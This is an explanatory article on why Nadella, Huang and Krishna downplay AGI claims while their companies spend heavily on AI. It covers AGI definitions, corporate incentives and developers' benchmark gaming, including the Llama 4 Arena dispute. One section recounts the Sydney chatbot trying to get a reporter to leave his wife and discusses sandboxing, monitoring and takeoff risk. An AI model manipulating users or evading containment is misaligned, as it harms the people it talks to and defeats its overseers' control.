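# Why some big-tech leaders dismiss AGI claims while spending heavily on AI

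## What AGI means, and what these executives' companies sell

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, first used the term in 1997. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently a few years later, when he and others wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem, unlike the single-purpose programs of the time. Several AI companies have since declared AGI their goal.

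Since 2023, the heads of some of the largest technology companies have called AGI claims hype, the product of gamed tests, or a matter of definition, while their companies spend record sums on AI or earn record sums from it. The main examples are Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Arvind Krishna of IBM. Their doubts can coexist with this investment partly because of how each of them defines AGI and partly because of what his company sells.

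### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first published its Charter in 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, the system has to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that someone would pay for. The Charter does not specify which people the system must outperform, or how to count the work.

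Researchers at Google DeepMind, as Legg's laboratory is now called, instead proposed a scale with two dimensions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. AGI requires both, so AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is too narrow to qualify even though it beats the world's top scientists at that task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to be reliably correct, and placed those chatbots at the lowest level.

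| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks | Definition of AGI that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth is enough |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg: the mental tasks people can typically do |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's Charter |
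| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level, but they expect it to be very high, though probably not 100 percent.

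A hypothetical system might draft contracts, fix code, plan budgets and learn new office tasks, each time better than 60 percent of people trained in that work, but need someone to assign every job and check the result. On DeepMind's scale it is a Competent AGI, because it clears the 50th percentile and the scale grades autonomy separately. It fails the Charter's definition because it is not highly autonomous, and 60th-percentile work falls far short of the Exceptional level, where Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold. The Charter's wording does not settle whether beating 60 percent of workers already counts as outperforming humans. Two executives could therefore disagree about whether this product is AGI without either getting a fact wrong.

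The definitions also differ on whether a system has to be in use to qualify as AGI. A system normally produces economic value only after it is deployed, so if a law or cautious managers blocked deployment, even a very capable system might never be shown to meet a standard based on paid work. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, whether or not it has been deployed.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as reasoning, memory, attention and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and a sample of people, then calculating the share of people each system beats in each faculty. The sample is a cross-section of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 scale used people skilled at the task. Changing the comparison group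 can change a system's ranking even if the system stays the same. Forecasts can also depend on how AGI is defined. When Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI" on a podcast in March 2026, he was responding to a definition the interviewer had just offered him (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*).

### Benchmarks, and what AI can do in late 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In each task of François Chollet's original ARC-AGI benchmark, the test-taker sees a few grids of coloured cells before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Gaming a benchmark means raising the score without a matching gain in the ability it is meant to measure. A developer might do this by training a model on leaked answers, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues want test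 questions kept private.

As of December 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also helped to solve famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. That is still less than half, and the index covers only freelance projects, so the result does not show that any system meets the Charter's definition. But executives who were unimpressed in early 2025 were judging much weaker systems.

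### Four kinds of AGI scepticism

"AGI scepticism" runs together four claims:

- The term is too vague to be useful.
- Current systems do not qualify.
- AGI is far off.
- AGI will never come.

A person can hold one of these without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

People who complain that AGI is a vague term may still think very highly of the technology. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very sloppy term" around the time he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build it. OpenAI has also had trouble fitting the term into its own plans. In July 2024 the company told staff about a five-level scale of progress, from chatbots up to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the scale did not mention AGI. The company's 2026 statement of principles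 puts less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Related terms are also used loosely. When IBM (2026) published its third-quarter results, Krishna said that clients "are now deploying Super Intelligence". IBM's clients are presumably using something less capable than superintelligence as DeepMind's scale defines it, which is AI that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks.

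The claim that current systems are not AGI can become outdated as new models are released. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, worked with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others on a score for how closely a model matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of thinking. According to Kahn, the best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 57 percent. That result was good evidence about GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, so anyone repeating the claim has to check it again. The claim also requires a definition of AGI, which makes it hard to reconcile with the complaint that the term means nothing.

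"AGI is far off" is a forecast. Testing it requires a definition of AGI and a number of years, and executives often give neither. Five years may seem short to a researcher but very long to a company ordering chips for next spring. This category also includes people who think today's methods will stall but new ones might succeed.

The claim that AGI will never come is much stronger, because it rules out every future method too. Listing what current systems get wrong does little to support it, since new models keep succeeding at things earlier ones got wrong.

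Only some ways of dismissing AGI claims conflict with spending on AI. An executive can think the term is useless, or that no system yet deserves it, and still expect to profit from AI that writes code and answers customers. Even someone who believes AGI is far off or impossible has reason to spend less only if the investment needs AGI to be profitable.

### What Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM sell

All three companies make money from AI, but at different points in the supply chain, so the belief that AGI is near would affect them differently. An executive's commercial interest is a reason to examine their argument more closely, but it does not make them wrong.

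Microsoft, under Nadella, rents out computing power through its cloud service, Azure, and sells software such as Microsoft 365, increasingly with AI built in. Its revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was $92.3 billion, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Azure brought in $33.2 billion of that, up 48 percent from a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Microsoft's capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was $45.2 billion. This was more than Azure's revenue, though other Microsoft products also use those assets. Microsoft also had a backlog of $677 billion, which is revenue that business customers have contracted for but Microsoft has not yet earned.

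If customers thought AGI was near, they would probably reserve more computing, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would look more valuable. The stake added about $0.2 billion to Microsoft's profit in that quarter, after subtracting $3.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. But until April 2026, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI would have curtailed its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). When Nadella spoke about AGI before that date, he therefore had a contractual reason to prefer that nobody declare it. Over time, AGI may also threaten Microsoft's software sales, because the company sells much of its office software per user, and AI that could do most office work might leave fewer users to charge.

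Nvidia designs the chips that fill the data centres. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, roughly double the year before, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for about 93 percent of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). These were the first results since Huang, the company's founder, stepped down as chief executive. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

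More than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large cloud data centres. Secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarises the filing with the US securities regulator that gives this figure. Much of the capital expenditure of Microsoft and its rivals is therefore income for Nvidia, which gets paid for a chip whether or not the buyer profits from it. Nvidia benefits if a belief that AGI is near makes buyers afraid of falling behind, but it would lose little if they thought AGI was far off, as long as ordinary AI services kept them ordering. The danger for Nvidia is that buyers lose confidence in both AGI and ordinary AI services. If orders fell, it would still have to honour its supply commitments, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion.

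IBM, under Krishna, is much smaller in this market and sells mostly to large organisations. Its revenue for the quarter to September 2026 was $17.1 billion: $7.8 billion from software, $5.3 billion from consulting, $3.7 billion from infrastructure such as mainframe computers, and a little from financing. Its AI business consists largely of helping other companies run AI on their own systems and data. AI-related work made up about 30 percent of consulting revenue, or some $1.6 billion, according to *IBM三季度软件收入增长8%撑起业绩，AI咨询占比提升* (鲍, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. But total consulting revenue was flat, so AI projects may be replacing older work more than adding to it.

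A rush to build data centres can hurt IBM. Its shares fell 25 percent on 14 July 2026 after it warned of weak second-quarter results, The Straits Times reported in *IBM shares plunge 25% as customers shift spending to AI* (2026). In a letter to investors quoted by Whiting (2026) in *IBM Shares Plummet On Q2 Earnings Warning*, Krishna said that in late June clients had moved their spending towards servers, storage and memory to secure scarce equipment before prices rose. Sales of IBM's mainframes and the software that runs on them fell short. Krishna also admitted that IBM had been too slow to adapt. IBM also benefits from demand for hardware. In the following quarter, its revenue from distributed infrastructure, the part of its hardware business outside mainframes, rose 31 percent.

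If clients believed AGI was close, they might spend even more of their budgets on computing power and wonder how long they would need consultants. IBM does better in a world where AI is useful but hard to install, secure and manage. Krishna described such a world to analysts in October 2026, saying that "deploying more models or building more agents will not be enough" (Kovar, 2026, *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*). He may well be right, but IBM's sales staff would also want clients to hear this.

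## Satya Nadella on AGI, from "benchmark hacking" in 2025 to "AGI-pilled" in 2026

Satya Nadella has run Microsoft since 2014. In *Satya Nadella*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in February 2025, he made his best-known comment on AGI, dismissing AI companies' claims to have reached it as "benchmark hacking". In November 2026 he told reporters that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who has become convinced that AGI is coming and will change a great deal. The two remarks are closer than they sound, because both were about the economy and he didn't predict in either when machines would match people. The difference was in how seriously he took the possibility that one AI model, or a handful, could come to dominate the economy.

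### What he meant by "benchmark hacking"

Nadella made the remark after Patel asked about Microsoft's AI revenue, which was then $13 billion a year. Patel calculated that at its current growth rate, this would reach $130 billion in about four years. He asked what anyone would do with that much machine intelligence, and whether Microsoft would need AGI to sell it. Nadella talked about the wider economy instead. If intelligence was about to become abundant, he replied, the first sign should be faster economic growth, but the developed world was growing at only about 2 percent a year. He said the industry was getting ahead of itself "with all this AGI hype". Shortly afterwards he dismissed "self-claiming some AGI milestone" as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said his own benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent.

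Nadella may have used "benchmark hacking" to accuse developers of gaming tests to inflate their scores. Or he may have meant that "AGI" is itself the benchmark, and that any company can reach it by choosing a convenient definition and announcing success.

The transcript favours the second meaning. Nadella mentioned no test, leaderboard or score in that answer. He objected to companies "self-claiming" a milestone, meaning that the same company sets the bar and judges whether it has cleared it. In his next sentence he used "benchmark" for economic growth, which nobody can train a model on. When Patel later asked him whether AGI was "a thing", he said he had a problem with the definitions. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella dismisses AGI milestones as nonsensical benchmark hacking* interpreted him the same way, linking the complaint to loose definitions and to recent news of the AGI definition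 in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. He seems to have used the same adjective again that October. TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025) reports that he agreed with Sam Altman that the term AGI had become "nonsensical", but it is a summary of a talk-show appearance and so weaker evidence than a transcript.

The meanings overlap, since a developer could define AGI as a certain score on a test and then train for that test, but they call for different evidence. The relevant evidence for Nadella's point would be a company declaring AGI by a definition that suited it and that most outsiders rejected. Finding out whether companies had gamed leaderboards would neither establish nor refute his point.

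Nadella used "hype" in a slightly different sense, to mean a company getting carried away with what it could supply and losing track of what customers found valuable. A company that did this could "go off the rails completely", he told Patel. His standard for AI was close to the opposite of the one used by Google DeepMind's researchers, who grade a system on what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it. For Nadella, even a system that met every definition of AGI would have achieved little until other industries had used it and grown faster as a result.

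### If AI does today's work, who does tomorrow's?

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked whether a system would ever automate all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella replied that cognitive labour "is not a static thing". An AI agent might take over sorting his email, he said, but he would then have to review the three draft replies the agent selected for him. Somebody would also have to manage the agents. Nadella already had about ten, and he imagined a new kind of inbox to which they would send problems and requests for instructions.

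Nadella summed this up by warning against confusing the knowledge worker with the knowledge work. Machines could probably take over the work, he argued, and the worker would move up to something else. He had earlier described a precedent in how multinational companies made forecasts before the personal computer. People sent faxes, someone compiled them into a memo, colleagues wrote in their numbers, and a forecast emerged perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email eliminated nearly all of those steps, but companies still employ people to make forecasts.

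If he is right, "all the work people do" is an awkward standard for AGI, because people keep taking on new kinds of work. A system that could do everything office workers did in 2025 might be unable to do much of what they do in 2035. OpenAI's Charter has the same problem, since it refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying a year.

Patel then asked whether AI would ever get to the second thing, the new work. Nadella said that it might, but that by then "there will be a third thing".

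That reply is too weak. It assumes that automation will keep creating new tasks and that people will be the ones to do them. History supports the first assumption quite well, but it is a poor guide to the second because earlier tools could not learn the tasks they created. A spreadsheet could not learn to interpret a forecast, for example, so a person had to. A machine that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would take over those tasks too, and such a machine is roughly what people mean by AGI. Nadella offered no reason why AI should always take up new work later than people. Elsewhere in the interview, he argued for keeping a human involved because someone has to be legally responsible for what an AI system does, but one person can be responsible for a great many agents.

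Patel then said that horses are still useful on ground that cars cannot cross, but nobody employs millions of them any more, and the same could happen to people. Nadella answered that this considered only "one very narrow dimension". He said that society has valued a narrow set of activities called cognitive labour for about 200 years, and that people can do much else. He asked whether AI and quantum computers discovering new materials would take anything away from the rest of what humans do.

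This answer is better, but it addresses a different question. Nadella had started by arguing that new cognitive work would replace the old. Now he was allowing that cognitive work might lose much of its value, and suggesting that people would be valued for other things. He had already given the example of the person who helps him with his physical therapy, and had conceded that the idea might sound naive. Wages could move towards work that customers want a human to do, but Nadella did not address the question raised by the comparison with horses, which is whether there would be enough of that work at decent pay.

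Patel also argued that Nadella's hopes for growth depended on what he was calling hype. Patel estimated total human wages at around $60 trillion a year, so adding tens of trillions of dollars of output would mean automating or supplementing labour on a huge scale, which sounds a lot like AGI. Nadella did not dispute this, but turned to how the gains would be shared, saying that in a stable democracy "you can't just have a return on capital and no return on labor". He called this another limit on how far companies could deploy the technology, so his answer to mass displacement was partly a prediction that voters would not accept it.

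Paul Roetzer has since made the same point in response to a later version of Nadella's argument, saying that human agency might drive the value yet require fewer humans, according to SmarterX, a consultancy. In its 2026 survey of more than 2,100 professionals, 71 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next three years, and 13 percent expected a net gain. Few respondents share Nadella's optimism, though the survey records only expectations and cannot settle whether AI will require fewer workers.

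### Risk, liability and the courts

In a 2017 book, Nadella wrote that people might be "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limit. Patel read him the line and asked whether superhuman intelligence would arrive while he was chief executive. Nadella gave no date and talked about trust and the law.

His reasoning was roughly that the legal system assumes humans own property, hold rights and are liable for harm. An AI system can do none of these things, so when a company lets one act, some human has to answer for the result. Even the most powerful AI would therefore be using authority a person had delegated to it. Alignment means that a system reliably pursues the aims its makers intend, and he said that for the same reason developers have to get it to work "and be verifiable in some way". Presumably few people would accept liability for a system that nobody could check.

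Patel's listeners would have had in mind a worse danger that researchers call takeoff, in which AI improves itself so fast that people lose control of it. Nadella conceded that this "may be a real problem", but he expected trouble in the courts well before then, because no society would let a person escape blame by saying an AI did it.

Patel objected that one of the world's many societies might have more permissive laws. Nadella replied that rogue states and cyber criminals already exist and that the rest of the world makes them face consequences. This is somewhat reassuring about a country that harbours hackers, but less so if the harm from a single uncontrolled system is too large to undo.

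Relying on liability has a deeper problem. Liability applies most directly when a company sells or deploys a system, but a takeoff could begin earlier, inside a developer's own laboratory. Courts also tend to act after the damage, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds what it is worth. Nadella's argument is a good explanation of why banks and hospitals will be slow to hand decisions to AI agents, but a much weaker reason to rule out the scenario Patel was asking about.

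Patel reminded Nadella of Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to get a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, and asked what the plan was for agents that might misbehave in similar ways for weeks at a time. Nadella said Microsoft should set aside computing power for alignment research, and engineers should watch AI systems while they run, as security teams already watch ordinary software for attacks. He said some of this was engineering and some was "real science problems". He wanted a guarantee that an agent would stay inside its sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, and he thought giving AI a physical body might be another threshold. Patel pointed out that AI systems were already out of the sandbox, since they could search the web. Nadella then proposed controlling what they did there instead, for example by limiting where an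 agent could run the code it wrote.

Nadella doubted that a company's announcement of AGI would mean very much, but he also thought that powerful AI could do serious harm if nobody could govern it. These views are compatible, because a system can cause harm and raise questions of liability whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

### Disbelief in AGI, or belief in a slow arrival?

Many people concluded from the interview that Nadella did not believe in AGI. Patel introduced it by promising to explain why Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI but does believe in 10% economic growth". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*. But the claim in the body of the post is only that he does not accept that AGI will come "anytime soon", which leaves open whether it will come eventually.

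The post also drew on Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, joined as a second interviewer and began by contrasting Nadella with the "AI bro" who thinks that AGI is coming. Nadella replied that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but that these were early days. He cited Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who had said that AI should be either a guardian angel or a "cognitive amplifier". Nadella took this to mean that AI is a tool.

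Nadella already thought of AI as an amplifier in February. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him then whether an AI could ever have the judgment to sit on Microsoft's board, he described software that keeps human directors on topic during meetings, and he used the same word for it.

Nadella said the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years, or perhaps 150, to produce visible growth, and that AI might do the same in 20 or 25. The delay occurs because a company has to change how it works, not only its software, before it becomes much more productive.

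Towards the end, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nadella seemed to expect slow and uneven progress in the short term but to agree in the long run with the people who predict AGI: "Sam [Altman] will be right, eventually." Patel also asked about spending, and Nadella answered that question without accepting or correcting the interpretation.

Both readings have some support. If AGI means doing all cognitive labour, and there is always a third thing, then AGI never arrives, which would make Nadella a disbeliever by definition. He also kept calling AI a tool. But he had told Patel in February that AI "may" get to the second thing, and in November he said that Microsoft was building a "superintelligence team" to prepare for the "five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" still needed. He also described a future in which companies would give an AI agent a computer and leave it to work "fully autonomously",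 with Microsoft charging per agent as well as per user. His plans to charge for such systems suggest that he thought they were possible.

The slow-arrival reading is therefore closer, though it needs one correction. Nadella estimated that the economy would take 20 to 25 years to change, but he did not estimate when a machine would be able to do what people can. Someone could expect AGI in three years and still expect the growth figures to take twenty. The two interviews show that he thought the term AGI was badly defined and that the effects would be gradual.

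### From "I just don't see it" to "it's over"

In February 2025 Patel had also asked where the profits from AI would go. Nadella was confident that no single model would take them all: "I just don't see it." He gave three reasons. Corporate buyers insist on more than one supplier. Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would hold the closed ones in check. And if AI turned out to be as powerful as people said, governments would not let private companies take over.

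In November 2025 Dwarkesh Patel described a case in which those checks might fail. People become valuable by learning on the job. If the leading model could do this too, and its copies worked in every trade and pooled what they learned, it would improve faster than any rival and know how to do every job in the economy. Nadella agreed that if one model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match and you shut shop", but he thought this unlikely. Programmers were using several models, much as companies use several kinds of database, and he did not expect one model to win in every field, country and type of customer at once.

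Over the following New Year, Nadella was still arguing that AI should amplify people. On a new personal blog, he described AI as "a scaffolding for human potential vs a substitute" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Verge's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is now blogging about AI slop* quoted his phrase "cognitive amplifier tools".

By June 2026 his tone had changed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he told Ben Thompson that the leading models "seem to have no limit", and agreed when Thompson suggested that they had a very large appetite. He also said that his view of what a model is had changed. He had first thought of models as a service that software calls on and that remembers nothing afterwards, and then thought that they might be like databases. "They're really more than that," he said. He said that what mattered was their ability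 to learn, and that every company needed its own learning system.

In such a system, he explained, a company writes private tests of good work in its own business, lets AI models practise on its own records, and keeps the improvements. It can then swap one model for another without losing what it has taught them. Nadella thought these tests might be the most valuable intellectual property a company creates, and that it should keep revising them as the models fail in new ways. He evidently has no objection to benchmarks if the people who need the work done write them.

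Nadella argued that companies without such a system were in danger in an essay posted on X on 14 June, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*. The essay had more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. He warned that every industry might end up surrendering its value to "a few models that eat everything they see". This could happen because a firm that feeds its expertise into a model it does not control may be teaching that model to serve the firm's competitors.

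Nadella compared this to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out whole industrial economies. In a passage that Climateer Investing (2026) reproduced, he said that the GDP numbers of that period "looked fine on the surface, but the displacement was real". In 2025 he had made growth the real benchmark for AI, but a year later he was pointing out that an economy can grow while large parts of it suffer. He still thought growth was necessary. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the network in July that AI must lift GDP or the story would end badly. He now wanted AI to deliver both growth and a reasonable spread of the benefits.

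The essay was still hopeful about workers. According to Free Press Journal's *You Can Never Offload Human Learning*, Nadella called what a firm's people know "human capital" and the AI capability the firm builds and owns "token capital", and claimed that human capital "only becomes more valuable" as token capital grows. This repeats the argument about shifting cognitive labour and has the same gap. People's knowledge becomes more valuable when AI needs it, but it may lose value once the AI has absorbed it, which is the danger Nadella described.

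Over the rest of the summer, Nadella told AI companies that they had to earn "social permission" from the public and that people would not tolerate talk of eliminating jobs (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*). He had used the same phrase with Patel in 2025 when discussing AI systems that cause harm. According to a hostile account by Bellamy (2026), *Microsoft CEO wants people to shut up about AI being bad*, he also told the Wall Street Journal that too much talk of doom was making the public harder to win over. In September he called the industry "way too self-obsessed" and said that ordinary people wanted to see the benefits (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*).

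The "AGI-pilled" remark followed in November, when Nadella spoke with reporters after his speech at Microsoft's Ignite conference. According to The Verge's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level" he was asking how a political economy would organise itself around AGI. He did not say that AGI existed or when it would. He also did not think that today's leading models were conscious, though he called the question "a good debate".

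A reporter then asked about Anthropic, which was adding office products that compete with Microsoft's. Nadella said it was a mistake to see this as a contest between technology firms, because "the model has no limits". He said it could be a healthcare company or a financial services company, and could even take over the government. If intelligence has network effects, so that a model improves as more people use it, he said the model might absorb everything a firm's employees know, and he asked what the firm would then be for. He added that no politician could win an election in an economy with capital and no labour. If it came down to a single firm, he said, "it's over", and everyone would end up as some kind of affiliate of Anthropic.

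### What changed, and what Microsoft stands to gain

In November 2026, Nadella was worrying about almost exactly the case that Dwarkesh Patel had described to him in November 2025. At the time, he had said it would be game over but was unlikely. He still gave no probability, but he now talked about it as the main thing an economy had to guard against. He had also grown more concerned about labour. In February 2025 he had asked why anyone should worry that all cognitive labour would go away, and now he was asking what would happen to democracy if it did.

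Nadella still had no definition of AGI and no date for it, and he still judged the technology by its effects on the wider economy. He had believed since the first interview that voters would reject an economy with no return on labour. That belief seems at odds with his new alarm, because if the political economy really "will simply not tolerate" domination by a few models, as he wrote in June, the danger should correct itself. The globalisation comparison suggests how he might reconcile the two, since voters did eventually react to outsourcing, but only after the factories had closed.

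Nadella also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm. Microsoft competes with Anthropic and OpenAI to sell AI to businesses, and it benefits when customers use many models and keep their data and software on Microsoft's systems. Ojha's *Satya’s Convenient Truth* called the June essay's title an excellent sentence for the head of Microsoft to say, since Microsoft "is the ecosystem business", but added that Nadella was probably right. Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* similarly argued that the risk is real and that Microsoft also needs to avoid depending on a few model developers. Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform* (2026) read the essay as a rebuke to Anthropic and OpenAI.

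Nadella's warnings fit Microsoft's interests as an operating company, but Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest investors and has a large deal with Anthropic, as InternetUA's *Вони можуть «з’їсти» економіку* (2026) noted. It would therefore share in the profits if a few models did take everything. Thompson had teased Nadella about this conflict in June, and Nadella replied that Microsoft was an operating company and its investing was "more of an accident".

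It is unclear why Nadella changed his view. The models had improved much, and a model developer had started selling office software. In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI had also dropped the AGI terms from their contract, which may have made it easier for him to use the term, though it would not explain a fear of monopoly. He had also seen a model company disrupt a market that Microsoft had led. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, had almost no competition at the end of 2024, but by November 2025 its market share was below 25 percent, according to Dylan Patel's figures. Nadella told Thompson that the real change came when "Anthropic showed up with a model" and a new approach, in which the AI works through a programming task on its own.

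That episode is the best evidence in these interviews for his warning, but it supports only half of it. An established company lost most of its market share within a year, so a better model can clearly break into an industry very fast. However, the share went to several rivals. Dwarkesh Patel put Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and the start-up product Cursor at around a billion dollars of revenue each, with OpenAI's Codex close behind. In late 2025, at least, programming looked more like the crowded market Nadella had predicted than the monopoly he later feared.

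## Benchmark gaming in practice: the Llama 4 leaderboard dispute and tests that are harder to game

When Satya Nadella complained of "benchmark hacking", he was probably objecting to how companies define AGI. But taken literally, the phrase means that AI companies inflate their test scores. If that explained most of AI's apparent progress, Microsoft and its rivals would be spending heavily on something much weaker than it looks. Scores do influence investment. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by a single leaderboard.

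The charge of benchmark gaming, taken literally, is right about several famous scores that turned out to be misleading. It is much harder to apply to AI's recent results on real freelance projects and previously unsolved mathematical problems.

### How a score can rise when ability does not

One cause is contamination, which means that test answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web. Somebody may post a test and its solutions there, or the people who wrote the test may have taken the questions from public pages. A model trained on those pages can later recall answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions on its own, and the answers to a random 20 have leaked into its training data. It will also get about 8 of the 40 questions it could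 not solve, so its score will rise to about 68.

Developers can also report results selectively, for example on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now run by LMArena. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53 percent of their matchups.

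Suppose a developer submits five identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. Each copy gets a limited number of votes, so by chance their ratings come out at 1188, 1194, 1201, 1205 and 1212. The developer publishes the copy rated 1212 and withdraws the rest. The model now looks 12 points better than it is, even though every vote was honest.

Testing more copies increases the expected gain, but each extra copy adds less. The figures below assume random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of ratings fall within 10 points of the true rating.

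| Identical copies tested | Expected rating of the best copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

The gain is proportional to the errors, so extra votes that halve the errors also halve the gain. If the published copy keeps receiving votes, its rating should drift back towards 1200.

A developer can also tune a model to please voters by repeatedly collecting the answers they preferred and training the model to write more like them. If voters like long, confident, neatly formatted answers, the model's rating can rise even if its answers are no more correct. The rating is still evidence of what voters like, but it is misleading when the developer presents it as evidence of general ability.

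### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two AI models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Its announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was different from the version people could download. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

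Researchers accused Meta of manipulating the leaderboard. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that an executive denied the allegations, and Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions. In Meta's defence, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and the entry had "Experimental" in its name. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Meta did not mention that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

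LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena ranked the ordinary version below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

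Tuning a chatbot for conversation is legitimate, and some people may well prefer the result. Meta's mistake was to advertise one model with another model's rating. It is harder to tell whether the company meant to deceive anyone, since it had disclosed part of what it was doing.

### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also tested many versions in private. They analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025, and collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site to look for unreleased models. They found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Adding LMArena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43.

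Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They had begun investigating because LMArena seemed to show users a Cohere model less often than its rivals' models.

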